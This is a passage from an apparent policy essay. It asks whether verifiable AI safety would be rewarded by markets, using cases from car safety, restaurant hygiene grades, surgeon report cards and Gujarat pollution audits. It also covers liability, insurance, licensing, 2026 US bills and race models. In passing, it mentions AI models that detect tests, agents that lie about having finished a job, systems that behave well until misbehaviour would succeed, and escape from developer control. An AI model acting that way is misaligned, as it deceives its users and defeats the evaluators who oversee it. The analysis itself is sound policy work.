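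The results under full disclosure partly support premise 1. People who could identify the good system almost always chose it when they used one at all. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the system was right 90% of the time, and earned roughly 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. The researchers suggest this may be due to overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI. If real buyers behave this way, a developer that proves its system is better will win fewer customers than the simple arithmetic implies.

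The experiment tested accuracy, not protection against catastrophe. A participant who picked a lemon could see the mistake at once, whereas the buyer of a credence good may never see it. The sellers were also simulated, with fixed prices and free labels whose error rate participants knew, so the study could not show whether good suppliers would leave the market or careless ones would improve. Erlei and colleagues note that safety is harder to measure and explain than accuracy, and that users might underestimate the risks even under full disclosure.

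## What happened in other industries when safety became visible

Real sellers, unlike the simulated ones in the lemons experiment, can change their behaviour when outsiders get a better view of it. Carmakers, restaurants, heart surgeons and Indian factories have all come under this kind of scrutiny.

### Seat belts and crash ratings

In October 1955 Ford announced safety features for its 1956 cars. Every car came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to cushion the impact of a crash. Buyers could pay extra for a padded dashboard or for seat belts, which were about $9 a seat, according to Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time*. Buyers could see what they were getting, and most of the harm from going without it would fall on them and their passengers. If premise 1 is right, many of them should have paid for the optional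 features.

Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that one in seven Ford buyers took the belts, far more than Ford had expected. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division and had pushed the campaign through, gave the same share in November 1956 and added that 43% had ordered the padding. The two figures may not be independent, since Ronan may have relied on McNamara, who wanted to defend his campaign. But McNamara was at least in a position to know, and the claim often made in retellings, that only 2% of buyers took the belts at a price of $27, is probably wrong about the share.

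Six in seven buyers turned down the belts, a cheap device that might have saved their lives, though one in seven is a respectable start for an unfamiliar product. According to The Henry Ford museum, the campaign didn't raise Ford's sales, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence that it hurt sales, since Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet. A rival that ignored safety therefore lost no ground, even though buyers could easily tell which cars offered belts.

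Car buyers couldn't see what a belt would do in a crash. Ronan reports that many people thought they had a better chance if the crash threw them out of the car, and feared that a belt would trap them in a fire. In December 1954, crash researchers at Cornell University had published evidence that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. An insurance company and a seat belt maker had asked Cornell to study the subject, and military medical bodies sponsored the later work. This was good evidence, and it was available before the 1956 Ford went on sale, but it hadn't persuaded enough people. General Motors was also disputing the value of belts at the time.

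People who had belts in their cars also often didn't wear them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, put belts in about 40,000 cars in 1949 and 1950, and a follow-up found only about 1,000 customers using them. Around 1980 only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts, according to AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline*, and use grew fastest between 1984 and 1987, when 29 states made it compulsory. Many people didn't value the protection or didn't believe in it, so it is hard to blame all of the low use on sellers hiding something.

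Crash-test ratings let buyers compare the safety of whole cars. The US government began publishing results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, later added its own tests. Insurers pay many of the bills when people get hurt, so they have little reason to overrate a weak design. In 2012 the institute began driving cars into a barrier so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit it. Many models did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn the same rating.

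The ratings changed how manufacturers built cars, but some models improved only in what the tests measured. The effect of ratings is also difficult to separate from that of regulation, which grew over the same decades. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that safety technology linked to federal standards added an average of $2,428 to the cost of a 2019 passenger car. This includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily before a standard required it.

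### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants in Los Angeles County changed much faster. County officials had inspected kitchens for years, but diners did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted for hygiene grades. Inspectors began issuing letter-grade cards in January 1998, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display them in the window. Diners could now read the grade before they sat down, and the inspectors worked for the county rather than the restaurants.

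*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspections, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after restaurants were given hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. This is good evidence for premise 3, because cleanliness began to raise revenue only once customers could see it. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants that were free to hide their grades improved almost as much as those that had to show them. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts this, but these restaurants may instead have improved because they expected the rule to reach them soon.

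Higher restaurant hygiene scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie tried to rule out leniency by counting hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. For years this was one of the best-known successes of public disclosure, and officials and commentators cited it when other cities debated similar grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation. In the years before the cards, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Los Angeles and its neighbours were recovering from it in 1998. Reported salmonella cases per head fell that year by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County,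 which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found much the same "effect" there.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion but report that the decline in illness is statistically insignificant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. That comparison matters most because the outbreak was in Southern California, so the health benefit now looks unproven. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. But the fall in illness was the main evidence that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens, so the rise in scores is now harder to interpret. Scores sometimes rise because inspectors become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's research found grade inflation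 in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The dispute has lasted partly because the harm is rare. Los Angeles County had around 20,000 restaurants but averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella between 1995 and 1999. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out in an earlier version of their re-analysis that a few outbreaks cause most such admissions, and that methods careful enough to avoid false alarms would miss even a substantial benefit. They had already found, when designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and its county, that even a 20% fall in admissions would be hard to detect.

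Customers respond to safety information when it reaches them at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores relative to those with higher ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions there by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

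Leslie warned against applying the lesson to every market. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he suggested that health insurers graded on a report card might pursue the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for their customers. Heart surgeons had already shown how this could happen.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

At the end of 1990 New York State began publishing the death rate of bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added the names of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published similar figures from late 1992. Bypass patients have an obvious interest in finding a good surgeon. State bodies compiled the figures, so surgeons weren't paying for their own ratings. The states also adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise a surgeon who took the sickest patients would look incompetent.

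No adjustment can include everything a surgeon knows. The records may list two patients as diabetic when the surgeon who examines them can tell that one is much sicker. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% chance of dying and 20 who each have an 11% chance, and the state's formula treats all 100 as alike. About three will die, or 3%. If the surgeon turns away the sicker 20, the death rate drops to 1% without any improvement in surgery. If those 20 each have a 20% chance of dying without the operation, about four of them will die instead of about two, and none of those deaths will count against the surgeon.

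In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. To study patients whom surgeons could not select, they followed everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not the patient later had a bypass. They then compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would imply, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a whole were not. Surgeons did more bypasses, and all the additional ones went to healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and second heart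 attacks also became more common.

When Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, they found that deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point, which made the report cards look successful. They attribute the drop to a change in who got surgery. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass, which fits that explanation.

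The report cards did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably treat them better, and healthier patients did slightly better overall. Dranove and colleagues also measured only the first few years, before bad surgeons had much time to improve or leave. But in those years a public, independent and fairly sophisticated score made the sickest patients worse off, even though patients bore the harm themselves.

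### Auditors who work for the factories they audit

In restaurants and hospitals, the checkers worked for the public. In the Indian state of Gujarat, however, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire and pay a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The auditor therefore works for a factory whose owners want readings below the legal limit, rather than for the people who breathe the air and drink the water.

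In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to measure how honest these audits were and then to change them. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same factories, usually within a few weeks. Auditors under the ordinary system had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and other fine particles, with 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% of factories exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

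Audit prices support the same conclusion. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but taking and analysing proper samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing all the measurements. An auditor known for leniency could expect more customers, and one who skipped the sampling could also undercut an honest competitor.

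The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, without announcing their visits.
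- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting better people. The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest factories cut the most. They also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories.

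Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business, even with occasional rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to invent numbers. Some cheating continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

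Arrangements like Gujarat's are common, but their results are rarely measured. Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, and many borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings in which the ratings of an agency paid by borrowers diverged further from those of an agency paid by investors when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Despite the scandals in both industries, they knew of no reform before theirs that had fundamentally changed an auditor's incentives.

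### Four conditions, and how AI measures up

Making safety visible helped most when buyers themselves bore the harm, failures were frequent enough to measure, evaluators did not depend on the organizations they evaluated, and scores were hard to game. No case fully met all four conditions.

| | Harm falls on the buyer | Failures frequent enough to measure | Checker independent of the checked | Score hard to game |
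|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | Mostly | Yes, because testers stage them | Yes | Partly |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Dirty kitchens yes, serious illness no | Yes | Partly |
| Surgeons' report cards | Yes | Barely, for a single surgeon | Yes | No |
| Gujarat before the reform | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gujarat after the reform | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Frontier AI system | Only for ordinary faults | Only for ordinary faults | Rarely | No |

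Ford's seat belts don't fit the table because they had no score, but they show that even when buyers bear the harm, which is the first condition, they may still not pay to avoid it if they underrate the danger. The Gujarat reform shows that this condition isn't strictly necessary, since factories cut pollution that harmed strangers once an official with the power to shut them down could trust the readings. Where AI harms people who never bought the system, better information would also need to reach an official with that kind of power. When a coding agent wrecks a company's software, the harm falls on the customer, and in such cases a frontier AI system meets the condition about as well as a restaurant does.

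The coding agent's customer can also count its failures. Nobody can do this for catastrophes, and the Los Angeles dispute shows how quickly counting becomes unreliable even for a familiar harm with hundreds of cases a year. Carmakers' critics got around this problem by crashing cars on purpose, and AI evaluators try to do the same by provoking models into misbehaving. But a model, unlike a car, may detect that it is being tested.

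AI most clearly fails the condition that the safety score be hard to game. To raise their scores, a surgeon had to find healthier patients and a carmaker had to weld extra steel into one side of the car. An AI developer can train its system on material that resembles the test, which may take less effort than either and be harder for an outsider to spot.

AI also mostly fails the condition about the checker, though this condition looks the easiest to meet. Developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems and largely decide which outsiders may examine them, and for how long. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it needs the developer's permission to examine the next model. Governments could copy Gujarat fairly directly by charging every developer a levy, paying evaluators from the pool, assigning them without asking the developer, and having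 a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. But with only a few leading developers, there would be much less room for random assignment than among 473 factories, and evaluators might still hope for jobs at the companies they examine. Rechecks would also be harder, because two AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about what to measure, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same number.

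## Harm to people outside the sale, and ways to charge for it

The customers of Gujarat's factories had no personal reason to pay more for goods from a cleaner factory, because other people breathed the soot. AI can also harm people who never bought it. This is a problem for premise 1, which claims that buyers would choose the safer system if they could identify it and it cost little more.

Private safety means that a system does not harm the person or organisation using it. Coding assistants that delete their users' files and bookkeeping systems that invent invoices lack it. Public safety means that a system does not harm strangers, either by helping an attacker or by escaping its developer's control. Economists call harm to strangers an externality because it falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller.

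Buyers have an obvious reason to pay for private safety, though they may underrate the danger, as most of Ford's customers apparently did with seat belts. They have much less reason to pay for public safety. A microbiologist who works on vaccines gains almost nothing from a filter that stops terrorists, and she loses time whenever it mistakenly blocks one of her questions. A criminal would pay extra for a system without the filter.

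The law partly determines which harms a buyer has reason to prevent. A patient who gets the wrong dose did not buy the hospital's software but can sue the hospital, so the hospital cares about doses. It has no similar reason to care if someone else uses the same model to learn how to grow a pathogen.

### An informed buyer who takes the unsafe system

Suppose an unsafe system sells for 100 and a safe one for 105, because safety costs 5. The unsafe system causes harm of 200 on average, 2 to the buyer and 198 to strangers. The safe system causes no harm, and buyers can tell the two apart by a free label that is never wrong.

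| | Unsafe system | Safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 105 |
| Expected harm to the buyer | 2 | 0 |
| Buyer's total cost | 102 | 105 |
| Buyer's total cost if the unsafe seller pays a charge of 4 | 106 | 105 |
| Buyer's total cost if both sellers pay a charge of 4 | 106 | 109 |
| Total cost to everyone, with no charge | 300 | 105 |

The unsafe system costs the buyer 102 and the safe one costs her 105, so she takes the unsafe one. She already understands the label, so a better label would not change her mind. She would switch to the safe system if the unsafe seller were charged more than 3 and passed the charge on in the price.

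The charge can be much smaller than the harm. A government that doesn't know whether the harm to people outside the sale is 50 or 500 could still set a charge of 10 and get the right result. But it needs to know which systems to charge, because charging safe and unsafe systems alike would leave the unsafe ones cheaper. A small charge is also less useful if each further step in safety costs more than the last, because developers would then take only the cheap steps.

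Billions of people who each face a small share of the risk from AI cannot negotiate with a developer to pay it to be careful, and each would prefer that the others paid. Such deals are easier when few people are affected. For example, a nightclub with two neighbours can buy them double glazing, or they can jointly pay it to close earlier.

### Externalities or competition

Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, argued in his essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety when safety would reduce performance. A commenter objected that consumers often value safety highly, and that makers of cars and baby products advertise it. The commenter agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but blamed externalities. The commenter thought the safety of advanced AI would not be a big problem if it threatened only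 its developers and their customers.

Dafoe replied that the two of them meant different things by safety. He meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than that of a customer choosing a product. He granted that competition rewards safety where it helps a competitor win, but he was concerned with the part of safety that adds nothing to performance. He also agreed that harm to strangers can make a race much worse, but maintained that a close contest can erode safety even when competitors risk only themselves. He compared this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Bidders spend heavily to win, and spend more when the prize is larger.

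For example, two developers might be level in a race for a prize of 1,000. Each can take a precaution against an expected loss of 80 that would fall only on itself. Skipping the precaution raises a developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 100, so both skip it. Each still has an even chance of winning, but now also has an expected loss of 80. If the prize were 700, skipping would gain only 70, and both would keep the precaution.

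As Dafoe pointed out, there is an externality even here, because whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the other's. But it falls on the rival, so a charge for harm to strangers would not remove it. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused to strangers might therefore still take too little care, contrary to the reader's view. In the race for 1,000, a developer that bears the full 80 still skips the precaution, and would take it only if skipping cost more than 100.

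The reader is probably right about the larger part of the danger. In the buyer's example, strangers bear 198 of the 200 in harm, and charging for all of it would keep safety worthwhile even under strong race pressure. If a close rival raised the cost of safety from 5 to 150, a charge of 198 would still be enough, while a charge of 4 would achieve nothing. Dafoe's point matters most when the prize is very large, as many developers believe it is in this race.

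Unlike the reversed explanation, neither of them blamed the problem on ignorance about which systems are safe. In Dafoe's terms, verification moves some safety out of the neglected remainder, because a developer can win customers by offering safety that customers want and can see. Safety that protects the public mostly stays in the remainder, since customers who can see it may still decline to pay for it.

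### When the buyer is also a victim

Premise 1 is easier to defend when the danger is misalignment rather than misuse. An aligned AI system is a better product for its buyer, because a misaligned one would be working inside her own network with access to her passwords and accounts. Fair labour practices at a shoe company, by contrast, leave the buyer with much the same shoes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* makes the related point in a footnote that companies will not treat a failure that hits much of the population as an externality if it also hits them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight.

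In the example, the buyer would choose the safe system without any charge if her own share of the harm rose from 2 to just over 5. A share that large is quite plausible for everyday misalignment, since an agent that lies about having finished a job mostly harms the person who assigned it.

The defence is weaker if a system behaves well until misbehaviour would succeed. Even then, if laboratory researchers kept catching a family of models carrying out careful plans against the people they worked for, customers might pay for a model less likely to do so. They would not have to understand the evidence themselves, just as airline passengers do not have to understand an aircraft's safety case.

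Even then, customers would pay only to avoid harm that their own choice can prevent. If a hospital buys the safe system and a bank buys the unsafe one, the hospital protects its own records but is still exposed to a disaster that starts at the bank and reaches everyone. A buyer who is certain that such a disaster would kill her still gains almost nothing by paying 5 more, because her purchase barely changes the chance of it.

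Buyers' concern for strangers has the same limit. In the example, a buyer who counted a stranger's loss at just 2% of her own would choose the safe system. But the example assumes that each sale adds another 198 of harm to strangers. If the danger comes from the system existing at all, one buyer's refusal to buy it removes very little of the danger.

### Liability, and disasters larger than the company

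Somebody therefore has to make developers pay for harm to people outside the sale. In 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield examined market forces, liability law and regulation as incentives for AI companies to be careful, and found gaps in all of them. A biased tool for predicting reoffending harms people accused of crimes, who don't buy it. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible, and future generations cannot penalise the companies that harm them. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country. If one developer suddenly leapt ahead, its advantage might be so large that customers and courts would have little influence over it. In that case, Askell and her colleagues expected checks before release to work better than penalties afterwards.

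Liability lets victims make a company pay after it has harmed them. In the buyer's example, it would be strong enough even if victims recovered nothing 98% of the time, because the seller would still expect to pay almost 4 per unsafe system, which is more than the 3 required. Courts also don't need a test that works in advance, because they examine a failure that has already happened. But proof of safety can still be worth money to a developer, because independent evidence from before the release is a good defence where liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

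Liability, like a warranty, works much less well for catastrophes. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield noted that such a company may give too little weight to the worst risks.

An example shows how quickly the incentive shrinks. Suppose a developer sells a million unsafe systems, each with an expected harm of $200, for a total expected harm of $200 million. That total could represent a fairly likely disaster or a much rarer and larger one. Assume the developer can pay up to $131 billion, the amount Anthropic has on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing ahead of its public share sale.

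| Chance of disaster | Damage | Most the developer can expect to pay, per system sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 billion | $131 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | $13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 trillion | $1.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $200 trillion | $0.13 |

The expected harm is the same in every row, but in the last two the developer expects to pay less than the $3 that would change the buyer's choice. A company could lose more than its cash, though. If Anthropic were worth ten times its cash and a disaster wiped out its entire value, the expected loss would be below $3 only in the last row. But the table also assumes that victims always win and collect everything. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims might have to share what was left with other creditors.

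Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. In a large enough disaster, Anthropic could still pay no more than its assets are worth.

A careless developer can also damage its rivals. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models were not to blame. A careful company therefore has a selfish reason to want rules for the whole industry, because its own care only partly protects it.

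### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance lets a developer pay regular premiums instead of a rare, enormous bill after a disaster. If the developer can prove that its system is safer, the insurer can charge it less, and the savings can cover the cost of the proof.

Insurers have commercial reasons to care about safety, which LawAI, a legal research institute, explains using the example of cars. Insurers compete for customers by offering cheaper cover, and the most direct way to do that is to reduce the risk. Once they have sold a policy, they save money on every accident they prevent, so they encourage safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* takes cyber insurance as its model. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards, and those with good safeguards pay less. The trade body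 techUK has argued that AI insurance could work similarly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

An insurer can reward safety only if it can tell which systems are safe. Suppose that half of all systems are unsafe, as in the buyer's example, and an insurer covers the harm to strangers. If it cannot tell the systems apart, it has to charge every developer at least 99. A careful developer then pays 99 for harm it will never cause and saves nothing by being careful. With a perfect check, the insurer could charge careless developers 198 and careful ones almost nothing.

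The developer also has to want the insurance. A company that can lose only its own assets has little reason to insure against harm to strangers that exceeds their value, just as a penniless driver has little reason to insure the cars he might hit. This is a good argument for making insurance compulsory, as many countries already do for drivers.

The insurer must also be able to pay, which is hard when many customers suffer losses at once. If 10,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of an expensive failure, and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year. If all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw causes every failure, it might receive no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a single year. The average is still 100 a year, but premiums that easily cover 100 claims would not cover 10,000 at once.

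Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting their cover for it. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude even claims over products that merely incorporate AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to introduce its exclusions, and other insurers were developing dedicated AI cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most of their clients had not checked their cover.

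When insurers withdraw cover, a business has more reason to choose a reliable system. But no insurer then inspects the system or offers a discount for proof that it is safe.

Catastrophes are even harder to insure. Anthropic told investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Cheap verification would help with expertise, but it would help with capacity only by making disasters rarer, because a $20 trillion loss is too big for insurers however well they understand it.

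Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer they own together, and a government could make them buy cover from it for catastrophes only. Each member would want to monitor the others because it would help pay for their disasters. But the members would also be rivals, and they would have to show their joint insurer work that they now hide from one another.

### Procurement rules and licences

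Procurement rules set conditions on what an organisation may buy. A government that buys AI for its hospitals and tax offices also answers to the people outside the sale so, unlike a private buyer, it has a reason to insist on public safety.

Suppose a developer sells 100 systems at a profit of 30 each, 20 of them to a government that starts to accept only safe ones. Ignoring the rule would lose the developer 600 in profit, while making all 100 systems safe would cost 500, so it might make them all safe. But the developer could also spend 100 on a safe version for the government and keep selling the unsafe one to everyone else. Procurement therefore protects the public best when keeping two versions is expensive. The protection also depends on what the government wants, and a defence ministry may prefer a system that refuses fewer requests.

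Under a licensing rule, a developer may not sell a system until it has shown that the system meets a standard. A developer that fails loses everything it would have earned from sales. Because this loss comes before anyone gets hurt, the incentive to meet the standard does not weaken when a disaster could cause more damage than the company could pay for. A licensing rule in a big market also applies to developers based abroad who want to sell there, which partly answers the worry that developers will relocate.

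A licensing rule also determines who loses when a test is inconclusive, as Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons was. If officials have to prove that a system is dangerous, the developer can go ahead after an unclear result and has little reason to pay for a clearer test. An unclear result keeps the product off the market if the developer has to prove that the system is safe, so a better test could be worth billions to the developer. Licensing could therefore create demand for the cheap checks that premise 4 requires.

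However, licensing could do serious damage if the safety check is poor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. They might keep a safe system off the market for a year and approve a dangerous one in a week.

### The American proposals of 2026

American proposals in 2026 differed over who should have to prove what, and who should check it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for testing and auditing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the power to block or reverse releases that did not meet the standard. Anthropic's policy framework of the same title would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. California and New York already required developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their test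 results.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, was much more cautious about blocking releases. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk before blocking it. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

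These are all failures of public safety, so the draft addressed the harms that buyers have the least reason to prevent. But it made the government prove the danger, so a developer with an ambiguous test result could have gone ahead. An official who must wait until a risk is imminent may also have very little time to prove it.

Independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and reported any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could have paid them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Gujarat's auditors had competed in much the same way. Banning fees that depend on the result would not prevent such competition while developers chose their own evaluators.

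Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties had introduced in July. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. It would have barred every other agency from suspending a model and overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

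Anthropic promised to rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people assume a circulated bill states what its sponsor is asking for. That seems fair, since a legislator who receives a weak draft from a company known for safety has little reason to propose a stronger one.

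Amodei asked for considerably more in his November essay. He proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier AI as a whole. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems build their own, more capable successors. The speed limits would therefore apply to work inside the company, which buyers do not see and a licence to sell does not cover. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, which a White House accord also encouraged.

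Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. In his reading, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A month later, its chief executive asked Congress to limit that process. This was not necessarily hypocritical, because Anthropic may have been in the same position as the two developers who skipped the precaution. Both would have gained from a rule against skipping it, but neither would have gained by following the rule alone.

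Congress had passed none of this by early December. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January and might pass a bill, though the White House might well resist it. Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

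If researchers produced a free and perfect test of public safety before Congress acted, the buyer in the example would read the result, compare 102 with 105 and still buy the unsafe system. But the test would make good laws far easier to write. Officials could license systems with few mistakes, and insurers could charge careless developers more than careful ones. For public safety, verification makes such rules workable but does not replace them.

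## A two-developer race with a chance of being caught

Premise 6 requires that a developer gain more from showing safety than from arriving early. Whether it does depends partly on its rival. A four-month delay does little harm if the rival also waits, but it may lose the developer the race if the rival carries on. Game theorists study choices like this, and some of their models of AI races are simple enough to solve by hand.

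### A race in which nobody rewards safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

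How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one leads by 0.3 in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival would choose a level below 0.2 and win, because it prefers even a small chance of success to losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the rival could at best tie by dropping every precaution. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

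Over many such races, the risk depends on how widely capabilities vary. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to µ, and dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, a reckless team always beats a fully careful one. If µ is 3, the stronger of two teams leads by more than 1 in about 44% of races and can win those while being fully careful. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams with an enmity of 1.

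| µ | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Here too, the risk falls as the trade-off between safety and speed shrinks, even though nobody verifies the teams' safety. The risk in the last column falls more slowly because two teams that know they are nearly level still undercut each other on safety, however capable they both are.

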